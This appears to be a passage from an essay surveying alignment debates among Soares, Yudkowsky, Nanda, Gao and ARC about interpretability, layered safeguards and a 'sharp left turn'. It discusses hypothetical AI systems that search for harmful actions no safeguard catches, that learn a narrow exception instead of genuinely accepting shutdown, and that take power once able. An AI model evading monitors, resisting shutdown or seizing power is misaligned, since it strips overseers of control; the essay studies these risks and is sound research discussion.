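If a tenth of training runs turn out well, a system that passes the detector is much more likely to be one of them, and a few independent checks could raise the odds further. If almost none do, most systems that pass will be bad ones the detector missed. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the second case is closer to the truth, because they think present training methods normally produce bad goals. Researchers who hope for a second try assume that bad goals are more like the faulty translations, an accident that someone can trace and avoid next time.

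A tool that explained where a goal came from would therefore be more valuable than one that only detected it. An explanation might help developers raise the share of good systems they produce, whereas detection can only help them choose among the systems they already know how to make.

### Could understanding make AI more dangerous?

Soares endorsed interpretability, but he wrote that a "grim part" of him expected people to use it to make AI more capable long before it was good enough for the problems he worried about.

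Soares explained in 2023 that he expected researchers who came to understand how language models work to find a mess of coincidences and makeshift solutions. Untangling it is part of learning to aim a model at the goals we intend. But the tangle also makes the model inefficient and prone to errors, so the same work would make it faster and more accurate. Soares guessed that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment. Alignment researchers would then always be catching up, because every advance they made would also help someone build a stronger system that nobody could aim.

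*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* agrees that successful interpretability could be harmful for this reason. Some people in the field see the same effect as an advantage. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends looking for methods that lead from analysing a model to improving it. Goodfire's *Intentional design* promotes interpretability as a way to control what a model learns during training. The company, which has a commercial interest in this approach, compares present methods to steering a bus using a fogged-up mirror and a wheel that isn't properly connected. Control over what a model learns resembles the ability to direct what a system becomes, which Soares says is missing. A developer could use it to pursue either safety or performance.

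Interpretability has probably had little effect on AI capabilities so far. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 it had about 0.1 per cent as many people as capabilities work, and 0.01 per cent as much funding. Potts's examples of better models are real, but none suggests that interpretability is a main source of progress. As long as developers can improve models faster by training larger ones and seeing what works, insights from interpretability will add little.

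That is less reassuring about the future, because Soares worries about what happens if the field succeeds. People who understood a mind well enough to reshape it would very likely also know how to make it more capable, so passing harder tests would strengthen his objection. The order of discoveries and who gets to use them first matter most. The work would still be worth doing if researchers learned to aim systems before they learned much about improving them, or if they could keep the more dangerous insights private for a time. Small and partial successes provide little evidence about whether researchers will learn to aim systems or improve them first.

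### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

Nanda responds to many of these doubts by proposing to combine imperfect safeguards. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every safeguard has holes but the holes should be in different places. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin suggests that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people cope, provided that other methods cover what is missed.

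Combining safeguards helps much less if they share a blind spot. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attempts to cause a disaster. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 1,000, which gives the 99.9 per cent that Nanda uses as his example of high reliability. But if one attempt in 20 is of a kind that gets past all three, they fail together about one time in 20, even though each could still stop 90 per cent of attempts. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would hardly help.

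It's reasonable to expect different safeguards to miss different ordinary mistakes. But a system that understood all the safeguards might look for a harmful action that none of them would catch. The reply is therefore strongest for models that are dangerous but not much cleverer than their overseers. Nanda himself is pessimistic about reliable safeguards for systems that are far cleverer.

Readers of his 2025 post argued about this using chess. One pointed out that a person can beat Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human, if it starts without its queen, and suggested that safeguards might be like extra pieces that let people win against a cleverer opponent. Someone replied that Stockfish had trained for normal chess and might handle a strange starting position badly, whereas a superintelligence would have learned about a world that already contained these safeguards.

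Another program, LeelaQueenOdds, specialises in playing without a queen. Its reported rating is between 2000 and 2700 depending on the time allowed, so at its best it plays like a leading grandmaster despite the handicap. One reader tried many strategies against it and found that only luck worked. Someone else observed that everyone agrees a large enough advantage can beat any opponent, but it's hard to judge how large it must be. A superintelligence could also do things that no chess program can, such as changing the rules.

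### Knowing why an alignment method works

Gao's argument for understanding why a method works directly addresses the turn. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares working without that understanding to fixing broken software by changing settings that sound relevant until the problem goes away.

Suppose developers train a model to accept shutdown. The model might accept it because it generally defers to the people responsible for it, or because it has learned an exception for prompts that resemble those in its training. It would pass the same tests in either case, but it would be likely to accept shutdown in an unfamiliar situation only if it generally defers. An explanation of the model's internals could show which reason applies.

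Yudkowsky expects the exception. He compares it to training a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The false answer might survive in situations like those in training, but he expects it to break on very different problems, because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned. He thinks accepting shutdown similarly conflicts with pursuing almost any goal. If he is right, Gao's approach could still expose the exception and show developers that their method was going to fail, but the explanation might not supply a different method.

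A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked about another possible failure, in which researchers can explain a model's behaviour on each small region of possible inputs but have no explanation that covers all of them. A sharp left turn would take a system into regions that nobody had examined. Gao's argument therefore depends on whether the reasons a method works in present models also apply to later ones. An explanation can support a prediction if it describes something both share, such as a general habit of deferring to people, but not if it describes a few circuits that the next system replaces.

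### Will alignment carry over gradually?

In the most detailed reply to Soares's review, a researcher from ARC complained that Soares predicts existing methods will fail without saying concretely which change will break them. ARC describes specific ways a system could become far more capable than its training examples would suggest, and then asks whether an alignment method would still work.

The reply considers four possibilities. A model might search internally for strategies that work. Patterns of thought inside it might compete, and the most influential ones might take over even if nobody wanted that. The model might reason about how to think better. It might also create new algorithms that have alignment problems of their own. The researcher thinks some of these are serious, but none is fundamentally different from the problems of ordinary training.

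This rests largely on the hope that an already aligned system will try to stay aligned. If humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to develop a culture that served this aim. Similarly, an aligned model that found a better way to think would check whether the new way was safe. The researcher concedes that the model could try to stay aligned and fail, but sees this as a problem the model would help solve.

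Soares reconstructs a related argument from a conversation with another researcher, Vivek Hebbar. It holds that every training update teaches a system something about how to succeed and something about what to aim for, so enough updates on a good objective should make the system both capable and aligned. Soares answers that many of the system's abilities will come from elsewhere, just as people learn most of what they know from culture and books, and he expects these abilities to arrive without better goals. A commenter disputes his use of evolution, arguing that how people acquire values during their lives is much better evidence about trained systems than how evolution shaped the species.

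So the two sides differ on whether new abilities arrive through processes that an aligned system can supervise, and on whether the system is aligned before they arrive. Slow progress wouldn't settle this by itself, because however gradually an AI system improves, there will be a first time when it really could take power. Soares compares the problem to choosing a dictator by first making him pretend dictator of a town. He may behave well while the townspeople can still remove him, but commanding a real army gives him options he never had before.

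Good results on present models would not reassure Soares much, because he expects good results before the turn. People who expect alignment to carry over can count the same results as evidence for their view. Failures are easier to agree on. Two consecutive models from one company usually have much in common, so if a tool reads goals in the first but not the second, or an edit stops working when the prompt changes, both sides should expect that tool or edit to fail after a much larger change.
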